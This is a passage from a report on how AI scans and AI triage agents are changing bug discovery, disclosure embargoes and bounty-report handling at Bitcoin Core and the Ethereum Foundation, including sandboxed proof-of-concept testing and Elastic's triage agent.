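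Project Loupe, part of the payments company Block's open-source unit, found the bug with an AI scan in July, and a second developer found it independently in August, according to BTC-ECHO's *Leicht auffindbar*. This is better evidence of rediscovery than the BTCPay attack because both finders reported the bug to the project, but it is one case and neither finder was an attacker.

The fix still took about four months to reach all supported versions. Bitcoin Core released versions 30.5 and 31.3 alongside the advisory, but version 32.1 already contained the fix, so an attacker who compared versions may have had a head start. Chowdhary (2026) points out in *Bitcoin Core Node-Stall Bug Leaves 29.x Users Without a Fix* that operators on version 29 got no fix and had to move to a newer series. Support for version 29 probably ended on October 27, because the last version affected by the bugs disclosed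 on November 10 lost support that day, and the mining bug had affected versions up to 29.1. If so, the project still maintained version 29 when the first report arrived.

The new category is a sensible compromise because it keeps embargoes for bugs that are hard to find. Its weakness is that maintainers have to guess how hard a bug is for others to find. A team that uses agents could get some evidence by giving several fresh agents the same code without hints. If four out of five find the bug, a long embargo is probably pointless. If none do, the embargo has a better chance of working, though an attacker may have a stronger model or more time. The same test would suit the Foundation's own findings, since they came from agents.

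### Reports from outside

Outsiders also send the Foundation bugs through its bounty, and Shastry describes how the team tests them. Reports arrive through an online form, and software stores them, removes duplicates and does a first screening. The team then runs the reporter's proof of concept on an isolated virtual machine with no network connection, because a stranger's attack program could endanger the tester. Next, the team builds the affected client from a specific version of the source code and runs the proof of concept against it, again without a network connection. Finally, it replays the attack on a small test network with several clients, which can show whether a malformed block makes them disagree.

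The team removes personal details from each report before a group of AI agents rates its severity against the Foundation's rules. The agents also run the proof in the isolated environment to check that it does what the reporter claims. An agent must answer "unsure" when it can't tell. The reviewers then compare the agents' severity rating with the reporter's and with one based on the affected client's current share of the network, and a person settles disagreements.

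A working proof isn't enough for a reward. The team confirmed that one reported attack let a single peer overload a node, but rejected the report as out of scope because the attack used up about as much of the attacker's resources as the victim's. Baxevanis wants the same comparison of resources applied to the agents' own findings.

Shastry gives no figures for the rise in AI-written reports, but a maintainer of another project describes the workload in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (August 2026). The maintainer receives 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all written by AI, and usually three to five duplicates as well. At an hour each, triaging 20 to 40 reports would take between half and all of a working week.

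The software company Elastic built an agent to triage reports that arrive through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Elastic calibrated it on 3,300 real reports. Kakavas reports in *Agents vs. agents* that the agent costs about $2 per report and that its decisions match people's 85% of the time.

How useful 85% agreement is depends on what share of the reports are valid. If people reject 85% of reports, a program that rejected every report would also agree with them 85% of the time, but it would find no bugs. Elastic would need to show how many of the valid reports its agent recognises. Even if the agent recognised most of them, that would support using it to sort the queue, as the Foundation does, more than letting it close reports without human review.

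### Who does the work now

The Foundation has added people inside and outside the team. It had already paid independent researchers through ETH Rangers, which it launched with three partners in late 2024 to provide six-month stipends for public security work (Ethereum Foundation, *ETH Rangers Program Recap*, 2026). QED announced its contract with the Foundation in June 2026 and says its experience includes winning work in AIxCC, a US government contest for software that finds vulnerabilities by itself.

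In August, the Foundation advertised for a protocol security researcher. The duties include building fuzzing tools, auditing code by hand and coordinating disclosures, according to ThreatCluster's *Ethereum Foundation Enhances Security with New Protocol Researcher Role* (2026). Unlock Blockchain linked the job to the experiments Baxevanis described in July.

By November the Foundation had doubled its Protocol Security team. The Block reported that the Foundation called AI a "more urgent risk" than quantum computing because models increasingly find vulnerabilities faster than people can review them. The larger team may not spend all its time on bug reports, since the Foundation announced the expansion alongside its plan to replace much of Ethereum's cryptography by 2029.

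The client teams, who write most of the patches, may be getting less help. The Block reported that membership of Protocol Guild, a group that funds Ethereum's core developers, had fallen 9.5% to 172 people. The group's organiser, Trent Van Epps, warned that a funding shortfall could slow upgrades and force some development teams to shut down. If that happens, a larger security team could confirm more bugs while fewer developers are available to fix them.
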